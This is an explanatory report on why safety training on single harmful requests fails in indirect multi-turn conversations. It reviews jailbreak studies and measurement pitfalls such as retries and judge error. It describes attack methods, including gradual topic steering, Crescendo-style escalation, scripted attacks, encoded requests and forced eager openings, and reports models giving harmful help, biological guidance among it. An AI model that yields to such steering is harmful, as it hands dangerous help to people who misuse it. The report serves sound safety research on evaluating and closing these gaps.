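# Why safety training on direct requests fails to carry over to indirect conversations

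## What refusal training is and how a conversation can avoid triggering it

Refusal training is the stage at which developers teach a chat model to decline harmful requests. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge body of writing. Refusal training works fairly well on the case developers had in mind, a single message that openly asks for harmful help (a direct request). It works less well on an indirect conversation, a series of messages that reaches the same help by gradually changing the topic, without ever openly asking for it. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that one model that reads both images and text, with safety training on single messages, had a safety score of 73.20 on single messages but 26.94 in conversation.

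Suppose a developer has trained a model not to explain how to make a certain object. A user asks about the object's history, and the model answers. The user asks which variants existed, and the model describes three. Then the user asks how people made the second one, and the model explains, including the materials and steps. If the user directly asks for instructions to make the same variant in a new chat, the model refuses. The questions in the first chat were ordinary ones that a museum visitor might ask, with no garbled text or false claims.

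### One long text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It has no separate channel for dialogue, so a small program, the chat template, turns the messages into one text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical template, which wraps each message in markers, labels it with a role (the developer's standing instructions, the user or the model) and joins everything into "a single flat token sequence". The template then adds the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues the text from there until it produces an end marker. When the user writes again, the program repeats the procedure on the longer text. The details vary between developers. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a template with one dedicated separator token, and the *DiffusionGemma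 Technical Report* (2026) lists a further role for the output of software tools.

By the third question in the example, the model's input is the history h₃ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃), where each u is a user's message and each a is a reply. The model samples its third reply from a probability distribution that depends on this history. For the direct request, the history is a single message, h = (u*). The model's weights are the same in both cases, so apart from randomness in sampling, any difference in behaviour must come from the inputs, which are very different. The model wrote two of the five messages in h₃, and u₃ may be as short as "how did they make the second one?", which can't be understood without the earlier messages.

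### Teaching a model to refuse

The simplest way to teach refusal is to train the model on example requests paired with the answers they should get. For a harmful request, that answer is a refusal. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer given everything before it. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, except that developers mask the user's words, as Lambert explains, so the model uses the request to predict the answer but isn't trained to predict the request itself.

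Developers usually add a stage that works by preferences between answers. An example now has three parts: a harmful request x, a safe answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ that gives the help. In the classic version a second network, the reward model, assigns each answer a score r, and the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ is

P(y⁺ > y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With scores of 2 and 0, the formula gives about 88%. Training on many such triples raises the score of y⁺ relative to y⁻, and the chat model then learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, drops the reward model and raises the chat model's own probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Both methods compare two answers to the same x, so the developer relies on generalisation for any x outside the training data.

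*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, describes a first training stage with 91,642 examples that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, about 4.2% of the training signal. The preference stage for one model had 58,272 pairs of answers, of which only 5,088 were for harmful prompts. The other 53,184 paired a helpful answer to a harmless prompt with a refusal and marked the refusal as worse, to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Pairs for harmful prompts were scarce because, after the first stage, the model never complied with most of those prompts and so gave no bad answers to mark as worse. Such a procedure stops producing these pairs once the model refuses the harmful prompts on its list, even if the model would still comply with others.

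Those lists have mostly held single messages. BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, consists of 333,000 question-and-answer pairs (*Defensive M2S*, 2026). In *TRACE* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues trained five models on 400 triples of request, safe answer and rejected answer, none of which contained a dialogue, and used the same triples for the seven rival methods they tested. Part of the reason is practical. Collecting preferences in mid-conversation requires someone to talk to a live model, and Lambert notes that this becomes impractical when the person who writes the prompts cannot also judge the answers, because the conversation has to go on in real time. Preference data also works best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, so a stored dialogue becomes less useful after a few rounds of training, when the model would no longer give the same replies.

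Training data has included dialogues from early on, though. In an interface that Anthropic used in 2022, which Lambert reproduces, people held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies at the end. The leading developers publish little about what they use now, so the claim that refusal training uses single messages fairly describes the public datasets but is something of a guess about the largest commercial models.

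### Same help, different path

The comparison keeps the final help the same and varies how the user gets it. In the example, the reply to the third question must contain the same information that the refused instructions would have. A paragraph about craftsmanship that could appear on an exhibition label does not count, even though it is about the same object.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether a reply counts as harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the judge finds that it does. In *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks by conversation, the judge scores a reply against a stated goal. This gives the judge an advantage over the model, because an indirect conversation never states the goal.

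A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on how the replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested requests translated into languages that are rare in training data. The success rate was 96.0% under a crude judge that looks only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that checked how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

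Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. The best, JADES, breaks a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the replies in one dataset and 95.2% in another, though JADES and the first dataset come from the same research group. The second dataset left out refusals and kept the more ambiguous replies. On that dataset, a weaker judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but people confirmed only 64.7% of the replies it had flagged as successes. Replies late in a drifting conversation are probably often ambiguous too, so a mediocre judge could inflate the gap that researchers want to measure.

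The number of attempts can also inflate an attack's success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Studies of conversations often count an attack as a success if the judge flags any turn, as Li and colleagues do in *TRACE*. Under that rule, a model that gives harmful help in 5% of its replies, no matter what came before, would score 5% on single messages and about 40% on ten-turn conversations, even though it has no special weakness in dialogue. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that two rates support a conclusion only if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Its analogy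 is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

### Length, drift and purpose

A long conversation, a gradual change of topic and a user with a hidden purpose can all occur in one chat, but each can also occur alone. People often confuse the three.

In their survey, Li and colleagues compared asking a forbidden question directly, asking it repeatedly, and working up to it gradually from safe, related topics. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18%, and the gradual approach 71%. The order was the same for three other models. This suggests that making a conversation longer does little by itself, but the test has two limitations. Repetition fills the history with refusals, which may make another refusal more likely, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.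 The gradual approach also ended with the target request itself, whereas the user in the running example never makes such a request.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, built a cleaner control by placing harmless filler turns before a harmful goal, to match the length of a real attack without its content. They also gave the model the last message alone, and the whole conversation packed into a single message. Comparing these versions with the original conversation helps separate the effects of length, content and turn boundaries.

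A gradual change of topic is a property of the text. Most conversations change topic this way, and most are innocent. Someone curious might ask about the history of something, then its variants, and then how it is made.

A student writing an essay and a person planning harm can type the same three questions, and the model then receives identical tokens from both. No amount of training could make it answer one and refuse the other on that evidence. A user can also hide their purpose with a false pretext in a single message, or spread the parts of a plan over separate chats so that, as Li and colleagues point out in the survey, no one chat holds enough evidence of the plan. The comparison between direct requests and indirect conversations therefore looks at the same help in both cases and leaves out the user's motive. The report needs to explain why the model withholds certain instructions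 from anyone who asks for them openly but gives them to anyone who reaches them through earlier turns in a conversation.

### Directions and probes

The model's behaviour alone cannot show why it answered the third question, so some researchers examine its internal computations. A model processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the example here uses only two.

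Researchers give the model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and record the hidden state at the same position each time. If the states for harmful instructions average (5, 1) and those for harmless ones average (1, 1), subtracting gives (4, 0). This difference of means is a direction in the space of hidden states, and here it runs along the first number. A new instruction with the state (4, 1) lies past the midpoint, on the harmful side. The researchers then sort inputs by whether the model refused or answered them. If the states for refused inputs average (2, 5) and those for answered inputs average (1, 1), the difference is (1, 4), which runs mostly along the second number. Along this direction, the state (4, 1) falls on the answered side. In such a model, an instruction's hidden state could fall on the harmful side even when the model was about to answer it.

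In real models, researchers read the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction just before the reply begins. Husieva and Alvarez take this split from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that hidden states cluster by the harmfulness of the instruction at the earlier position and by whether the model refuses at the later one.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from hidden states. For the toy model, the rule "first number above 3" would work as a probe. Both methods can give misleading results. A difference of means picks up anything that separates the two sets, so if the harmful instructions are shorter, the direction may track length. Husieva and Alvarez match the topics of their harmful and harmless goals so that topic doesn't separate the sets. A successful probe shows only that the information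 is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers remove a direction or push hidden states along it and see whether behaviour changes. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction in 2024, models stopped refusing a wide range of harmful requests.

### Harm or the form of a request

A model that learns to refuse direct harmful requests may have learned to refuse harm, or to refuse messages that have the form of a harmful request. Harm and that form nearly always occur together in training data made of direct requests, so a good score on such requests doesn't show which one the model learned to refuse.

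In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political persuasion. Its rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it also began to refuse 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2%. Those requests are worded much like harmful ones, so the model may have learned to react to the wording, or just to refuse more of everything, rather than to recognize harm more broadly. Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts made its refusals more selective. On new pairs, refusal of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. This is encouraging for single messages, but it does not show whether the training would work in conversations.

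There are five possible explanations for the failure in conversation, and more than one may be true of the same model. The first is that refusal training never covered such conversations. Li and colleagues prove in *TRACE* that two models can have the same loss on single-message triples while one is safe at every turn of a conversation and the other at none. The second is that the model learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what makes it right. The shortcut may depend on a message looking like a harmful request, which an indirect conversation does not. Third, the model may represent the harm, in something like the harmfulness direction, without this signal triggering a refusal. Fourth, earlier turns, including the model's own replies, may make a helpful continuation more likely. Fifth, the harm may lie only in the combination of messages, leaving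 nothing in any single message for the model to recognise.

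## How often models fail in conversation compared with direct requests

Most models give harmful help more often in conversation than in reply to a single message, but the measured gap varies widely. In one set of tests from 2026, it was nine percentage points for one model and 55 for another, while three models did better in conversation. The variation comes partly from real differences between models and partly from how researchers count, since a conversation gives an attacker several chances and a single message gives only one.

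### Cisco's tests

The 2026 figures come from Cisco, which sells security products. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models (models that outsiders can use but not download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single messages and an average of about 466 conversational attacks. In a conversation, the attacker could adjust after every reply, for instance by rewording a refused request or splitting a task into parts.

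Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on single messages, 2.19%, but its rate in conversation was 11.16%. These rates represent 44 successful single messages and about 52 successful conversational attacks, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 2.74% to 24.68%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18.10% to 73.35%. Testing only single messages would show almost no difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversation.

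Reasoning also made a large difference for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Its failure rate in conversation was 88.30% with reasoning switched off, the highest of any model, and 43.47% with reasoning on, when it worked through a problem before answering.

Amazon's three models, unlike the others, failed more often on single messages than in conversations. Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of single messages but only 7.89% of attacks by conversation, the lowest conversation rate of any model. Cisco's team had disguised the single messages, for example with paraphrase or impersonation, so they were not direct requests in this report's sense. The team also deliberately included many that had worked well before. The disguises were apparently more effective against Amazon's models than the conversations were. For the other models, plain requests would probably have succeeded less often than the disguised ones,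 so the gap between direct requests and conversations may be wider than Cisco measured.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The messages and the conversations came from separate sets of tests with different topic labels, so some of the gap may be due to the choice of topics. Conley and Chang took the verdicts on success from Cisco's records and did not judge the replies again. They tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product would add. They present the results as a comparison of models, not an explanation of why the models fail.

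In July 2026, news outlets reported a Cisco test on biological weapons alone. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, the researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, which readers could easily mistake for biology results. The range and the number of models match the May report, which covered all topics, so the 88% is almost certainly Grok's overall rate. The article gives no separate success rate for the biology test.

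An earlier Cisco study tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that the success rate of attacks in conversation ranged from 25.86% for Google's model to 92.78% for Mistral's, two to ten times the rates for single messages. VentureBeat's *AI models block 87% of single attacks* puts the difference between the two rates at about 10 percentage points for Google's Gemma and over 70 for the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models.

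Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because alarming numbers help to sell defences. It ran the open-weight tests on its own proprietary platform, as Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models* notes. It also works with some of the developers it tests. Cisco's customer guide, *Shields up*, describes a collaboration with Anthropic on one restricted model and access to another from OpenAI. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want confirmation from researchers without a commercial interest.

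None of the public benchmarks or model cards that Conley and Chang reviewed reported the effect of settings such as reasoning mode, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. (A model card, or system card, is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests.) Conley and Chang also point out that Anthropic's public risk reports concentrate on catastrophic capabilities and do not give separate failure rates for single messages and conversations.

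### The same goals in one message or several

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison because every target model gets the same messages. The team trained language models to write the user's side of a conversation in advance, then ran these scripts against several target models. Scripts that succeeded reliably went into the collection, and a second model rewrote those that worked only on some targets. The team then retrained the script-writing models on the successes and repeated the process. This produced 10,389 scripts of two to six turns, aimed at 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Unlike Cisco's attacker, a script can't adapt when a model refuses.

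On the first try, the scripts succeeded against the five models in the main test between 67.7% and 83.3% of the time, according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The paper's headline gains of 54 and 34.6 percentage points on two of the models compare the new scripts with older collections of conversations, not with direct requests.

In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues compared conversations with single messages. They took the goals behind the scripts of each length and had another trained attacker write a single message for each goal. Each method got one try. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages had succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

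The design favours the conversations, though. Each script was included because it had already succeeded in testing, and the team grouped the scripts by how many turns they had needed to succeed. The single messages had not been selected for success. Choosing the five lowest categories adds a further bias, because some will have ranked low partly by bad luck and would tend to score higher on any second measurement. The direction of the result is believable, but 44.8 points is probably near the top of what this method could produce.

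### Earlier evidence

Researchers first measured the problem systematically in 2024, when Russinovich, Salem and Eldan at Microsoft automated an attack called Crescendo, which gradually escalates a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published the same year, experienced human testers talked to models with strong defences, including one called circuit breakers, and succeeded on more than 70% of the goals. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded at only single-digit rates against the same defences.

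That result convinced many people that single-message tests made models look safer than they were. But the comparison changed both the format and the writer, because people wrote the conversations and programs wrote the single messages. Skilled people might have written more effective single messages than the programs did.

The testers' 537 conversations have since become a standard test set. Song and colleagues replayed the user's messages from them to GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025. The attacks succeeded on the first try in 40.2% of cases when Llama Guard graded them and 70.1% when a GPT model did. The testers had written those messages in response to other models' replies, so the attack still works to some extent when nobody adapts the messages to the model being attacked.

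In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in a post titled *Helping People When They Need It Most*. It wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules after many messages. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations of this kind.

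A person in distress is usually not steering the model towards a forbidden answer, so these statements are more about the length of a conversation than hidden purpose. The 95% figure also can't show that the gap has closed without a comparable figure for short conversations. On harmful help, The Next Web reports that OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

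### More turns, more attempts

The main objection to all these numbers is that a conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single request does. A model with a constant 5% failure rate per reply will fail in about 40% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) if one failed reply counts as a failed conversation. That is about eight times its failure rate on single requests, even though the conversation made no individual reply more likely to fail.

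Repeating a request without changing it can get past a model's refusals. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023. According to their strictest judge, none of the requests produced a harmful answer when tried once, but half produced at least one when tried 100 times. A member of the team who read the answers put the share at roughly 42%. A constant failure rate of 0.7% per try would produce a 50% rate over 100 tries, and a test with one try per request could easily miss a rate that low.

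*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) tests the objection directly by comparing automated conversations with repeated single-message attacks on models from several leading developers. After accounting for what an attacker learns from refusals, it finds that the two methods work about equally well. Similarly, *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success within five turns against 35% for single messages, but five independent single-message attempts at that rate would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

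The third column of this table applies the same arithmetic to Cisco's figures, showing the rate that five independent tries would give at each model's single-message rate. Five is an assumption, since the number of turns in Cisco's attacks varied.

| Model | Single messages | Five independent tries (calculated) | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 10% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 13% | 24.68% |
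| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 22% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 63% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 75% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 88% | 7.89% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, five tries would account for nearly the whole gap. For GPT-5.4, they would account for less than half of it, and reaching 24.68% would take about ten tries. For Grok with reasoning and Nova 2 Lite, attacks through conversation succeeded far less often than repeated tries should have, which suggests that the turns of a conversation are not independent tries.

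The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. But if a model always answered the same 12 out of 100 forbidden questions and never answered the other 88, it would fail on 12% of them whether each was asked once or a thousand times. Real models fall between this extreme and the formula, so the calculated column is best read as an upper limit on what five blind repetitions could achieve. Extra attempts would then explain less of the gap than the table suggests.

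Many turns of an indirect conversation are also not attempts to get harmful help. In the museum example, the first two questions were about an object's history and its variants. No answer to them would have counted as harmful help, so the three-turn conversation contained only one attempt. The objection applies much better to an attacker who asks for the forbidden thing, is refused, and asks again in different words. Published attacks mix the two patterns, and a success rate alone doesn't show which pattern produced the successes.

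Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much the number of attempts affects success rates. They ran five published conversational attack methods on 159 harmful tasks, first with up to 50 exchanges per task and then with at most ten and no fresh starts. Against GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, one method's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% and another's from 35.2% to 15.1%. The rate for the method that relied on steady escalation barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%, so its success evidently did not depend on many retries. The study did not test single-message requests, so it does not show how often ten separate requests would have succeeded.

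The survey by Li and colleagues responds most directly to the objection. In their controlled tests, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the conversation than on matched increases in its length or the number of queries. Their gradual approach succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o, far more often than repeating the question did, which also suggests that the arrangement matters. But the model could see its earlier refusals when the question was repeated, and it could not have seen them in fresh chats. GPT-4o's success rate for a single direct request was 12%, so ten independent tries would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. The result therefore does not rule out that fresh chats would have done as well as gradual steering.

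Whether the gap comes from extra attempts or from conversation itself matters little to someone worried about misuse, because a determined user can keep talking or start over, and a model that complies on the tenth try has still failed. The distinction does matter for explaining the gap. If extra attempts produced all of it, the remedy would be a lower failure rate on every message, and there would be nothing special about conversations to explain.

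### Errors by judges

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies and the researcher counts any flagged turn as a success, about 26% of harmless ten-turn conversations will count as successful attacks. Making the model safer would not lower that figure, because the errors come from the judge.

Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a measured success rate. Each attack method came with its own test of success, so they compared those results with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. On GPT-5, the stricter rule lowered one method's success rate from 71.1% to 12.0%, but lowered the steady-escalation method's only from 24.1% to 19.0%. When they combined the stricter rule with the limit of ten exchanges, a method that had scored 81.1% under its original conditions scored 11.3%, and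 the best of the five methods scored 25.2%.

Requiring three judges to agree means missing some real successes, but a single judge can also miss many or flag harmless replies. Song and colleagues had people check a sample of verdicts on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model. Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. The other judge, a GPT model, had flagged none of those, but its verdicts matched people's on only 13.4% of the sample, and every mismatch was a harmful reply it had missed. In the main test on this model, Llama Guard had put the scripts' success rate at 83.3% and the GPT model had put it at 26.6%.

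The problem also affects strong, recent judges. Song and colleagues added two newer safety classifiers, which gave 73.5% and 43.9% on the same DeepSeek model. This difference of about 30 points is as large as many of the reported gaps between single messages and conversations.

Using the same judge for direct requests and conversations only partly solves the problem of comparing their failure rates, because the judge may be more accurate on one than on the other. A model usually either refuses a direct request or starts to help. Late in a conversation, it may give part of the harmful information in the middle of a history lesson, and a judge that sees only that reply can't take into account what the earlier turns contributed. Researchers would need to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for direct requests and for conversations of several lengths.

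### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between conversations and direct requests uses the same goals, the same number of attempts and a judge that is about equally accurate on both. The number of attempts is the hardest to match. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified request with the same settings and number of replies as the attack, alongside a test with a single try. They also want researchers to report the success rate at every number of attempts, because a single figure can be misleading. In their tests on Vicuna, another small open model, one attack succeeded 64% of the time and a second 32%. After they changed how many replies each attack could collect and how it could search, the first attack's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%.

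A comparison between conversations and single messages is fair only if both attackers get the same number of replies and both can learn from refusals. In a conversation, the attacker sees each reply before writing the next message. An attacker using single messages should likewise be able to read the refusal, rewrite the request and send it in a new chat, where the model can't see the earlier tries. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses nearly this design, with at most five turns for conversations and roughly as many calls to the model for the single-message attacks. However, its single messages disguise the request. To learn how refusal training on direct requests carries over to conversations, researchers would also have to test the plain request, repeated in fresh chats.

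Most of the well-known numbers fall short of this standard. Cisco's tests cover the most recent commercial models but don't use the same goals or number of attempts for conversations and direct requests. Song and colleagues match the goals, the judge and the number of attempts, but they use only conversations that had already passed a test for success. Zhang and colleagues control attempts and judges carefully but compare conversations only with one another. Nguyen and colleagues repeat direct requests as a fair test would, but they test only one small model, Llama 2, and include no conversations for comparison.

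The survey by Li and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison because it covers direct, repeated and gradual requests for the same forbidden content and matches the number of queries in its controlled tests. The escalation method also kept its success rate under a tight limit on retries. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that gradual steering raises the success rate more than extra attempts alone would. The size of this effect is unclear, and it could be far smaller than the headline 50-point gaps.

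## The view that training never covered such conversations

The simplest explanation of the gap is that refusal training contained many direct requests and hardly any indirect conversations. Models learn to follow a conversation from an enormous range of text, but learn to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. When a conversation falls outside that set, the model can still help but has not been trained to refuse.

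### Abilities that safety training missed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this problem mismatched generalisation. A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so it has many abilities that safety training did not cover. If a harmful request depends on one of these, the model may answer competently without the caution it shows elsewhere.

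Their clearest example is a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. They tested 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful help on 3% of them in plain English. When the researchers encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer, the rate rose to 34%. For Anthropic's Claude v1.3, it rose from 0% to 38%. GPT-4 probably learned the encoding in pretraining, but few people would think to include encoded requests in a refusal dataset.

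The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful help on only 3% of the encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. Its replies to 91% of them were unclear. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not close the gap and may widen it, because safety training has to cover every new ability.

They contrast this with a second kind of failure, competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some messages bring these aims into conflict. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows an eager opening. When the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an eager phrase, it gave harmful help on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the reply began with a plain greeting. The difference is only about five of the 32 requests, but it is in the direction the researchers' explanation would suggest.

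If the model fails because training missed a type of input, adding examples of that type should help. If it fails because its objectives conflict, more examples may not be enough, since the conflict comes from what training rewards.

An indirect conversation looks like a case of mismatched generalisation. To answer the third question in the museum example, the model must work out that "the second one" means a variant it described one turn earlier. It gets practice at this from the many dialogues in its pretraining text and from training on helpful chats, but not from refusal training on single messages. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation and left attacks over several rounds as an open question, so their evidence applies to conversations only by analogy.

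More recently, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured both halves of the mismatch on the same models in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote test questions by swapping letters according to a fixed rule, which loses no information but produces text that doesn't look like ordinary writing. They taught models the new form, either by further training or with examples in the prompt, and compared usefulness and safety before and after the change.

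Given only examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 percentage points on tests of knowledge, science and maths. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 12.0%. Usefulness therefore carried over to the new form much better than safety did, though the size of the gap differed greatly between the two models.

The most dramatic result was for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had a harmful rate of 74.3% in the new form after further training, compared with 13.3% in plain text. But a tenth of the training material was harmful examples in the new form, which may have taught the model some of this behavior directly. The gap also appeared when the team used only harmless material, and it often grew as they added harmful examples. Before this training, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on the rewritten questions and gave no harmful answers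 to the rewritten requests, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not misuse an encoding it couldn't read.

### A harmful concept and the query around it

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) tried to prove that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. They split a prompt into a concept, which is its information content, and a query, which is the wording around it. In a request for a cake recipe, cake-making is the concept and "tell me how to" is part of the query. An attacker keeps a harmful concept and changes the query. The new prompt may be unlike anything in the pretraining data, though both a person and the model can still understand it.

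The proof relies on two main assumptions. First, the concept alone determines which answers are possible, so a new query can only shift probability among them. Second, safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never removes them. The second assumption is plausible because the usual training objective penalises a model for moving far from its earlier version, so an answer that had some probability before training will normally keep a little afterwards.

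Suppose a harmful concept has n possible answers. The model's behaviour is then a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, which we can picture as a point in space. The point lies in a harmful zone if the harmful answers together have at least some threshold probability. With a threshold of 1%, an attacker would need about 100 tries on average to get one harmful answer. Safety training moves the point for an ordinary prompt out of this zone, and a new query can move it back by up to a distance r. Su and colleagues show that the attacker's chance of reaching the harmful zone is at least

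1 − γ(1 − Φ(a + r√(n − 1))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. The number a increases with the share of possible answers that are harmful, and γ measures how tightly training has concentrated models in the safest part of the space. A larger share of harmful answers or a larger r moves Φ towards 1, and the whole expression then tends to approach 1.

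However, γ can be very large, which weakens the guarantee. If Φ is 0.999 and γ is 2, the attacker's chance is at least 99.8%. If γ is 1,000, that minimum falls to zero. A model that nearly always refuses could easily have a large γ, so the theorem guarantees an attack only when training has not already made the model extremely safe. The proof also takes r as given, so it assumes that changing the query can move the model towards harm, which is what needs explaining.

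The framework is even harder to apply to a conversation. In the museum example, the last message doesn't contain the harmful concept, which the reader can recover only from the earlier turns. If we treat the whole conversation as one prompt, the model has written part of the "query" itself. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not fully account for multi-turn conversations.

They also used the theory to change training. For harmful prompts, they compared the new model with how the earlier model would answer the same prompt after a safety reminder, so that the penalty no longer pulled the new model back towards harmful answers. On one benchmark, the average success rate across ten kinds of attack and a plain request fell from 42.00% to 36.95%. The rate for the plain request alone fell by a similar amount, from 27.50% to 23.50%, so the model seems to have become safer in general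 rather than better at extending refusals to new wordings.

### New inputs with the same right answer

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the right answer to each input unchanged. If x is an input and y is the right answer, P(x) differs between training and use while P(y | x) stays the same. The coverage explanation depends on this kind of shift. The model should withhold the same instructions in an indirect conversation as it would after a direct request, but the text it receives is different from the text it was trained on.

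A developer could miss the problem if indirect conversations are rare in the training set. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 1% of direct requests and 40% of indirect conversations. If one training example in 1,000 is an indirect conversation, the model's average error on the training set is about 1.04%. If such conversations make up 30% of harmful attempts in use, the same model's average error there is 12.7%, solely because the mix of inputs has changed.

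Context changes the right answer to many questions. A question about manufacturing, for example, may deserve a fuller reply in a history lesson than on its own. But the comparison here concerns conversations that end in the same instructions the model would refuse to give directly. If those instructions are too dangerous to give a stranger, they are still too dangerous after two questions about a museum piece.

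Covariate shift can also occur when developers train on dialogues. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) points out that common methods train on histories written by the base model, although the trained model will face histories it wrote itself. *SaFeR-Steer* calls the broader problem, in which behaviour learned from single messages fails as a conversation gets longer, the "static-to-dynamic generalization gap".

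### When replies become inputs

A developer can add new wordings to a list of training examples. Conversations are harder to list in advance, because the model writes half of each one and every reply changes what comes next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem in programs that learn a task by copying an expert. One of their tests used a racing game. Standard training treats each moment of the expert's driving as a separate example and assumes that the program will later encounter similar situations. But the situations it encounters depend on its own steering. If it drifts towards the edge of the track, it may reach a position the expert was never in, with no example of how to get back, and its next action is then more likely to be wrong.

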